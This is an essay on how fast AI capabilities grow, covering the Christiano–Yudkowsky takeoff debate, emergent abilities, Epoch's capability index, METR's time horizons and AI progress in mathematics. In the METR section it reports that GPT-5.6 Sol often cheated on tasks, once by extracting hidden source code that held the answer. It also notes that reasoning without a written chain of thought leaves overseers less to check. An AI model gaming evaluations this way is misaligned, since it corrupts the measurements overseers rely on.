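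Several of the jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but they couldn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When they reached that range in 1919, the record rose about fourfold because planes had been getting faster for years. Someone who had tracked the speed and range of planes could have predicted this, and the same was true of missiles.

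Jumps also tend to come with trend breaks, which are sharp changes in the speed of progress. Trend breaks occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. Progress will probably be faster after a jump than before it, though Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

Two of the trends were about AI. Image recognition had only two years of earlier data, barely enough to show a trend. Chess is more informative. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no ten-year jump in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was four years.

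### Emergent abilities

A steady improvement can look like a jump. Suppose an AI system's ability at some small step rises by one *logit* every quarter. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose also that a useful task requires five equally hard steps of this kind in a row, and that failures are independent. The chance of finishing the task is then the chance of succeeding at one step, raised to the fifth power.

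| Quarter | Ability in logits | Success on one step | Success on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 0.002% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 21% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 53% |

The underlying ability rose by the same amount each quarter, but the last column shows near-total failure for three quarters and then a sudden rise. On a logarithmic scale, the same column seems to show progress slowing down, because success grows 58-fold, then 22-fold, then 7-fold, then 2.5-fold.

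In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether language models' abilities improve smoothly or jump. Wei and colleagues had described "emergent abilities", including multi-step reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their definition as abilities where models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and then do much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these leaps were produced by the scoring method. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, smooth improvement will look like a step. When they used continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct text, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some real leaps could exist.

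Later work supports part of their argument. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models and found a pattern very like the one in the table. Scores on the full problems stayed near zero until training compute passed a certain level, then rose sharply. A simple regression on the weaker models correctly predicted how the stronger ones would do on every intermediate step, and failed only on the last step, which was simple division. The paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

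Other results are harder to attribute to the scoring method. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Performance began to improve only once the models' error at predicting text fell below a certain level, even with continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time. Those models were small, so I wouldn't conclude much from this about the largest ones.

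*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed (the arbitrary starting numbers). As models grew, some seeds produced a sudden leap and others produced steady improvement, but the probability that a model would learn the skill at all changed smoothly. The experiments used toy models and partly reset language models because training many large ones costs too much. If large models behave the same way, a company that trains one model at each size could see a leap whose timing nobody could have predicted, even though the odds had been improving all along.

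A jump in test scores is poor evidence of a jump in the underlying ability, even though the claim that all jumps disappear when measured properly hasn't held up.

#### When only the whole task counts

However, if only the finished five-step task has practical value, the jump in value is real. A customer who needs the whole task done gets almost nothing in quarter 3 and a useful product in quarter 5. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability that looks sudden on a pass-or-fail measure should still count as emergent if a finer measure is smooth. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the answer depends partly on what a score means for mastery of the task. I think both curves matter for takeoff, because the one-step curve shows whether anyone could have seen the change coming and the five-step curve shows how quickly the world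 has to respond.

The forecast is also sensitive to the number of steps. If the task needs ten steps instead of five, the predicted success rate in quarter 5 is 28% rather than 53%.

A gradualist can answer that people will do the steps the AI gets wrong, so a system that gets half the steps right is already worth paying for. The economy also contains tasks of every length, and their total value should rise more smoothly than the value of any one task. Both points seem right for ordinary products, but they apply much less to the AI takeover Yudkowsky worries about, because a partial takeover has no commercial value and the AI would have no people to complete the steps it can't do.

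### No natural y-axis

When Christiano suggested comparing AI's rate of progress from one year to the next, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) didn't settle the question, and it resurfaced in 2026 as the more general argument that no graph of AI capability has a natural y-axis.

To say that progress is steady or accelerating, you need a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as with degrees of temperature. Test scores aren't such a scale. If you get 6 out of 10 on a maths test and I get 4, you are probably better at maths, but not 50% better. The scores rank us, and any rescaling that keeps the ranking is equally consistent with them.

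Two of the best-known graphs of AI progress look different mainly because they use different y-axes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen in roughly a straight line. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, has risen exponentially, but its logarithm follows the index fairly closely.

Taking either scale literally gives odd results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If every minute represents the same amount of capability, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings. The index avoids this problem, but it assumes that the curve linking capability to test scores has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Other curves could fit the data about as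 well and would space the models differently. The index can also bend upward if researchers add many hard coding tests just as models become good at coding, partly because it then gives more weight to coding.

I find this argument convincing when applied to claims that a graph is straight, but less convincing when applied to claims of a jump. Changing the scale can stretch or shrink the gap between two systems, but it can't add systems in between. It also doesn't change dates. If rivals take three years to match a new system on some test, that system's lead was three years on any scale. The 2026 argument's conclusion is that economic measures are the least bad, because people care about money directly. Yudkowsky's objection to those measures still applies, because friction and competition can make a system's earnings a poor guide to what it can do.

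### Release dates, ceilings and hindsight

A graph of public models also depends on what companies choose to release. Suppose a company's best system starts at a score of 0 and improves by 10 points a year. For two years the company holds back its best work, so its public models improve by only 4 points a year and reach 8. In the third year it releases everything, and the public score rises to 30. By the formula above, that is a jump of four and a half years (22 ÷ 4 − 1), even though the company's best system improved steadily. A real jump can also stay hidden for as long as the company keeps the system private.

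Benchmarks have ceilings, which can hide jumps. In the example above, three more logits would raise success on one step from 12% to 73%, but the same gain would raise a system at 95% only to 99.7%, which most people would call a minor upgrade. Researchers usually respond to a nearly full benchmark by writing a harder one, where the newest models start low. Someone who compares the end of the old curve with the start of the new one could conclude that progress had stalled and then taken off.

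Choosing which graph to use after seeing the data can also mislead. Suppose you follow 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of jumping in a given year. The chance that at least one jumps is 64%, so someone looking for a jump will usually find one, and it is just as easy to find a smooth trend. Yudkowsky predicted that if the future went as he expected and anybody survived, someone would fit a curve through the last three years and claim that everything had been on trend.

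One commenter under *A prior for technological discontinuities* objected that almost anything looks continuous if you dig enough, and that a better test is whether other people had time to react. European ships improved gradually for the people building them, but the change probably didn't seem gradual to the Aztecs. This test seems useful because the takeoff dispute is largely about warning, but you have to specify whose warning you are measuring.

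### AlphaGo

Most of these difficulties came up when Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo. The program beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce the win until January 2016. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained only a little innovation compared with earlier AI and yet broke the trend in Go. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was greatly exaggerating the break.

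Christiano wanted to plot Elo, a rating that predicts results between players, against time or spending. Choosing Elo affects the shape of the trend. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so, as *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) points out, a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in relative strength.

Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo a year. By DeepMind's estimate, which Christiano used without fully trusting it, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five ranks stronger than the best programs of 2012, which is close to what the trend predicted. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so AlphaGo Zero was 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware, and a bit more because programs that play against themselves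 tend to get inflated ratings. During the conversation he put the jump at five years, then seven to nine, and finally about ten.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made the past look predictable, and he doubted that the 2012 Go programs were as strong as their ranks implied. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. This is a good answer to the first objection, but it doesn't settle whether the old ranks were accurate.

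AlphaGo's jump shrinks if you plot progress against spending. Most earlier Go programs had one or two authors, while DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier program had used. With the same algorithm, going from the smallest setup to the largest raised its Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, equal to at least four years of progress on the old trend. *Performance Trends in AI* notes that exponential growth in hardware gave only roughly linear growth in Elo, so DeepMind needed a very large increase in hardware to gain that much. Nobody kept good enough records of earlier spending to say how much of the jump would remain after accounting for it. Even if spending explained the whole jump, the sudden decision to spend more would still have surprised everyone outside DeepMind.

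The forecasts are also less clear than people remember. Yudkowsky recalled superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) giving AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. Commenters on the published transcript found 65% on Good Judgment Open the day before the first game, and 64% on Metaculus, another forecasting site. Yudkowsky replied that both sites were open to anyone and that he had meant superforecasters.

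By then, though, everybody knew about the Fan Hui match, so the 65% figure shows that people weren't very surprised by the second match but is little evidence of how much the first surprised them. Yudkowsky said the first had shocked him more. Earlier forecasts varied a lot. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* extended a similar trend and suggested about a decade.

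I think AlphaGo Zero was a real jump in playing strength, equal to roughly ten years of progress when measured against time, and smaller when measured against effort. It is evidence against the view that AI progress was smooth everywhere. It is much weaker evidence against Christiano's view, because he expects jumps when a rich company enters a neglected field. It is also weak evidence about fields where several rich companies are already competing.

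### Conditions for a fair test

Christiano and Yudkowsky could have avoided much of this argument by agreeing on four things before anyone saw the results:

- The metric, including its scale and whether partial success counts. If there are several metrics, the list should be fixed too.
- The baseline, meaning which past results to use, what curve to draw through them, and whether a system's date is when its developer finished it or when the public got it.
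- The spending, in money, staff and compute, so that both sides know whether they are predicting progress per year or progress for a given effort.
- The threshold, in years ahead of the baseline, along with the result that would count for the other side.

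## Capability indices and time horizons, 2022 to 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon are two long-running series that come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Each puts many tasks on one scale, which makes it harder to pick a convenient graph afterwards. Neither adjusts for spending. Both rose fairly steadily for long stretches and began rising faster around 2024.

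### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark distinguishes between models only while their scores are in the middle of its range. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, addresses this by combining about 40 benchmarks of varying difficulty, which together cover about 200 models.

The method gives every model an ability, and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope (how quickly scores rise as models improve). A logistic curve connects them:

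expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2, and their difficulties are 130 and 150:

| Model's ability | Score on easier benchmark | Score on harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

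Epoch has only the scores, so it uses a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all of them together. Two models can be compared even if they were given different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

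One number can't describe everything a model does, and developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks. The y-axis objection applies too.

Epoch has also used this method to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls, which Christiano suggested tracking in 2021. He guessed that it halved every year, while Epoch estimates that it falls about sixfold every year. Efficiency has therefore improved much faster than the leading gradualist expected, but this is little evidence about whether progress is abrupt. The estimate also covers only training compute, and many newer models use far more compute when they answer.

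### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their capability by how long tasks take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

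METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. METR's human testers also come to each task with little background, like a new hire, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can replace two hours of an experienced employee's day. Thomas Kwa, one of the original work's main authors, complained in a January 2026 note (METR 2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

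### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch checked whether progress had sped up, using four measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in three of them:

| Measure | Content | First forecasts used data up to | Faster than one straight line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
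| Maths index | Several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Machine-learning problems under tight limits | January 2025 | No |

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Four others (a straight line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential) allowed progress to speed up smoothly. The remaining two were a straight line that could bend at one date and a pair of unconnected straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Developers train *reasoning models* to work through long chains of intermediate steps, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024.

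A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted later models. It used expanding-window cross-validation, fitting each curve to the earliest data, measuring its errors on later data, then adding one observation and repeating. Epoch had decided in advance to use errors over the following six months as its main criterion. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

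Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best across the three measures that accelerated. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and rose about two to three times as fast as the other. On any one measure, though, several smoothly steepening curves also fit well. Epoch tested how robust each ranking was by removing observations, and from those tests it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

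Whether AI progress sped up gradually or in one step matters for the takeoff dispute. The evidence that it sped up is much stronger than the evidence that it did so in one step. The success of Epoch's two-line fit doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the change, because Epoch knew by 2026 that reasoning models had been important, and nobody could have drawn a line for them before September 2024.

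WeirdML is an exception, where one straight line fitted best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on in recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a break.

### Two estimates of the break

Epoch AI has published two sets of slopes for the index that look inconsistent. Its analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until 8 April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the date of the change ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the ratio of the two slopes could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1. A later version, with data from 1 September 2026, gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and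 14 for reasoning models.

Part of the difference comes from where each analysis begins. The record rose from 104 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, then barely changed for a year. The earlier analysis includes that rise, while the later one starts at GPT-4, so its slow period begins with that flat year.

The other main difference is whether the lines have to meet. In the earlier fit they do, so a sudden step can appear only as a bend, and the best-fitting bend will tend to start before the step. This probably explains why the interval for the break ends in August 2024, a few weeks before the first reasoning models came out. A dating problem may also have made the estimated break earlier. The earlier table lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132 and a date in May 2024, while the later table lists a May version at 127 and a September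 version at 133.

The same data cast doubt on reasoning models as the only cause of the speed-up. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 126.5 in February 2024 and GPT-4.5, the last model on the non-reasoning line, at 137.6 a year later, a gain of 11 points without reasoning models. The slope of 6 is an average of that fast year and the flat one before it. Some of the speed-up therefore began outside reasoning models, or spread quickly from them to other models. Epoch warns that developers made several changes within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer, and that its division between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't perfectly clean.

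The pre-2023 figures are also very uncertain: the interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110. But if the central estimates are roughly right, the index rose quickly before GPT-4, paused, and then rose quickly again, so 2024 looks partly like a recovery from the pause.

### Nine months, then a steeper line

When OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the index's trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI's o1, released that December, scored 142.7, about sixteen months ahead of the non-reasoning line.

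These jumps are modest. The first reasoning models fell within Epoch's 90% range around the trend for non-reasoning models, so on their own they would hardly have been surprising. o1, however, was clearly outside that range.

The change in slope has mattered more than the initial gap between the lines. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 162.5. The non-reasoning line would have reached about 144 by then if it had continued, so Fable 5 was nearly three years ahead of that trend. The initial gap accounts for less than one year of that lead.

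Progress has been very regular since the break. Thirteen reasoning models set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, and all of them fell within about two months of a straight line. That is a small deviation, even though Epoch fitted the line to those same models, which makes the fit look better than a real forecast would.

No model beat Fable 5's score in the following twelve weeks. By the end of August the extended line had reached 165, while the record was still 162.5. The record was near the bottom of Epoch's 90% range, so the shortfall could be the start of a slowdown or just a gap between releases. The data don't include OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra.

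### Doubling times

METR's series also changes pace, by an amount that depends on which models you include. In its original analysis, from March 2025, METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The seven-month figure held for the whole period, but growth since 2023 was clearly faster.

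Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 293 minutes by METR's later estimate. Extending each trend from there gives very different forecasts:

| Trend based on models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 41 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | About 110 hours |

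The trends' forecasts hardly differ over two or three months, but after a year the highest is more than five times the lowest. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who had taken part in the 2021 conversations, had to choose between the trends in January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that the long-run trend pointed to a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, to allow for the possibility that growth had sped up. METR then estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the 24-hour forecast much too conservative.

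However, the interval around that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extrapolating any of the three trends to a February model gives a value within that range, so the measurement was too imprecise to distinguish the slow trend from the fast one.

Some of the measured acceleration also comes from the choice of tasks rather than from faster AI progress. For models released since 2023, time horizons doubled every 165 days on METR's old set of tasks and every 131 days on its new set. With the new tasks, the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new set is better.

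Within a few months, one series can still help predict the other. On 7 April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used the relationship between models' general capability scores and their time horizons to estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of about 16 hours. A month later, METR estimated an early version's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a wide margin of error. This shows that the two measures move together, but not that anyone could have predicted when Anthropic would build such a model. By some other measures, Mythos Preview departed clearly from trend.

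### Why METR's test now fails at the top

When METR added Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a model's 50% time horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the other 26.

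With so few long tasks, a handful of results can move the estimate enormously. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
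|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about twenty months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore looks either slightly worse than Opus 4.6 or far ahead of every earlier model, depending only on how cheating is treated.

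METR didn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score was slightly below the record at the time, which supports that judgment. But because METR relied partly on the trend to interpret an unclear result, that result isn't independent evidence that the trend is continuing.

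The lower part of the series is more trustworthy. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (November 2026), redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction under one plausible systematic error. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth between models stays the same. That growth would change if METR had used stronger human testers on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis couldn't check.

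In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry found that capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% time horizons by only 10–15%.

METR has since tried to raise the ceiling of its tests. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from a new set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

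#### Work without written reasoning

Researchers have also measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out any intermediate reasoning. Based on data from 2019 to April 2026, their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

GPT-6 Astra beat the forecast within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimates 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone. If that is right, progress was about three years ahead of the forecast. Astra can do nearly all of the test, so the test is too easy to measure its horizon precisely, but even the low end of the range is above the forecast for 2028. This matters for safety because a model that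 can do more without writing down its steps gives the people supervising it less to read.

### Are the gains mostly in checkable work?

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Code either passes its tests or fails them, and many mathematics problems have one correct answer. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch's study draw heavily on code and mathematics. Epoch accepts that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

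METR's November evaluations support this concern. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests, according to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*, a list of the group's smaller studies.

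The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extends the argument with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies.

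A large gap between AI's time horizons on benchmarks and on real work is compatible with METR's account. METR found that horizons in other fields had different lengths but grew exponentially at similar rates, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons on real work are shorter by a constant factor, the trend can still be used to forecast when AI will reach each level, with later dates. Slower growth on real work would be a more serious problem for these forecasts. But Naam's evidence for it covers only a few months, and he compares companies' records of real work with horizons inferred from another index. Employees may also give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hold the measured success rate down.

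The takeoff dispute depends on whether the checkable work includes enough AI research. Much of that research is programming and running experiments with measurable results, so a gap between coding and other skills wouldn't necessarily prevent AI progress from rapidly speeding up further AI research. Choosing research directions and designing good evaluations are harder to check, so these tasks could remain bottlenecks.

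### Scaling up from a low base

Another objection is that the fast period was a one-off. In 2024 reinforcement learning used only a small part of training compute, so developers could increase it enormously at little cost.

Suppose it takes 1 unit of compute out of a total of 100. Multiplying it by 100 raises the total to 199, about twice as much. Multiplying it by 100 again raises the total to 10,099, about 51 times as much. After the first increase, further progress should require much more compute and could return to its earlier pace.

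Even a temporary acceleration would put models permanently ahead of the old trend. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven months, they would stay about ten times longer than under the old trend, a lead equal to two years of progress at the old rate.

People who made this argument expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The index showed little sign of one up to June 2026, and the quiet summer that followed is too short to settle the question. Developers may also have found a new way to speed up progress by then. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has estimated Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

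But AI's contribution to its own development can't explain the break in 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, had a time horizon of about 22 minutes. Systems like that could write short pieces of code, but they weren't doing much AI research. People changed how they trained models, and progress sped up. In the simple model of research used earlier, this was a rise in *h*, the human contribution.

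### Which view do the series favour?

Christiano expected steady gains on measures that many people work to improve, and the straight line since 2024 fits that well. The new method also gave its inventor no lasting lead. GPT-4 had held the ECI record for nearly a year before another company's model narrowly passed it, but OpenAI's o1 led other companies' models for only three and a half months, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it. DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, passed OpenAI's first reasoning models in about four months. These dates don't depend on how the graph is scaled, and the leads shrank as Christiano's argument about crowded fields implies they would.

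Yudkowsky had also allowed for steady trends, so this is only weak evidence against him. Using the same probabilities of 80% and 60% as in the earlier example of a steadily improving product, it amounts to about 0.4 bits.

The trend break slightly supports Yudkowsky's view, since he had expected new algorithms to push the trend upward occasionally. A forecast that extended the non-reasoning line in the summer of 2024 would have been almost three years too slow by June 2026. The series were predictable for months at a time, but a single change in training methods was enough to make a two-year forecast wrong.

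Warning time also depends on how soon people notice a break in the trend. In simulations, Epoch could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. Its estimate of the April 2024 break used data up to December 2025, although Epoch hadn't built the index when the break happened. A delay of two or three months would leave plenty of warning in the gradual takeoff Christiano describes, but it would be far too long if improvement cycles took hours.

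Combined scores also favour the gradualist view because of how they are built. If a model suddenly learns to do one dangerous thing, and only one benchmark in 40 measures it, the overall score barely moves. Different abilities can jump at different times and still add up to a straight line. An index can therefore show that general progress has been fairly smooth, but it is poorly suited to finding a threshold in a particular ability, which is what Yudkowsky worries about.

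## Single capabilities that rose suddenly

An overall index can rise smoothly while one of the abilities it measures jumps, as AI's ability to break into computer networks roughly did in 2026. AI improved at mathematics through many intermediate steps, but these came so quickly that within five years it went from primary-school problems to one of the most famous unsolved problems in the subject.

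### Mathematics

In 2021, Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range in mathematics, with a long period in which it was better than most students but worse than professionals. Yudkowsky expected it to move through that range quickly. He has long argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks wide only to humans, and that the two are almost the same point on a scale from mice to superintelligence.

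In October 2021, the same autumn as their debate, OpenAI published GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school math word problems that provides a convenient starting measurement. OpenAI's system scored 55% on a sample of the problems, while a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

| Date | Result | Months since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | OpenAI's system does slightly worse than the children on word problems | – |
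| June 2022 | Google's Minerva solves 50% of MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems | 8 |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 25 |
| July 2025 | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard | 12 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2, with a proof-writing system called Aristotle, solves a little-studied open problem | 6 |
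| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem | 8 |

The whole progression took 59 months. Chess programs took thirty years to go from playing like ordinary amateurs in their first tournament against humans, in 1967, to beating the world champion in 1997.

AI's mathematical skills developed in a different order from people's. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the MATH benchmark in March 2021, the best model solved 7% of the problems. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. Fifteen months later, Minerva beat the student's score, yet it still got about a fifth of primary-school problems wrong. OpenAI's o1 beat the medallist's score in September 2024, with about 95% on a sample of the MATH problems. Models may have seen some of these problems in training, so their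 ability probably rose a little more slowly than their scores.

The Olympiad results are harder to explain that way, because the problems are new each year. In 2024, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, but people had translated the problems into formal language and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the contestants' time limit and scored 35, the minimum for gold. Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought this unlikely in 2021, and Christiano had given it the lower probability.

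#### FrontierMath

Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024 because few existing benchmarks were still hard for leading models. Its problems are original, and many take specialists hours or days to solve. Leading models at the time solved less than 2% of them.

A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, which looked like an enormous jump. But OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, and the version of o3 it released in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it. Public models reached 25% that summer and 40% in December. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the best score at 94% by September 2026.

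On the percentage scale, the last nine months of this record look like an explosion. In logits (the logarithm of the odds of success), the pace hardly changes:

| Date | Best score, leaving out the o3 announcement | Logits | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | −3.9 | – |
| August 2025 | 25% | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| December 2025 | 40% | −0.4 | 0.17 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 | 0.35 |

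These figures are rough because the scores may not all cover exactly the same problems and the first score, 2%, is an upper limit. Still, they show no break in 2026. A straight line fitted to the first three scores in logits would have given about 90% for September 2026, only slightly below the actual score.

#### From exercises to research

Research ability is harder to measure. The problem that GPT-5.2 and Aristotle solved in January 2026 was one of hundreds left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and few people had worked on it. On 8 September, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed in 2021.

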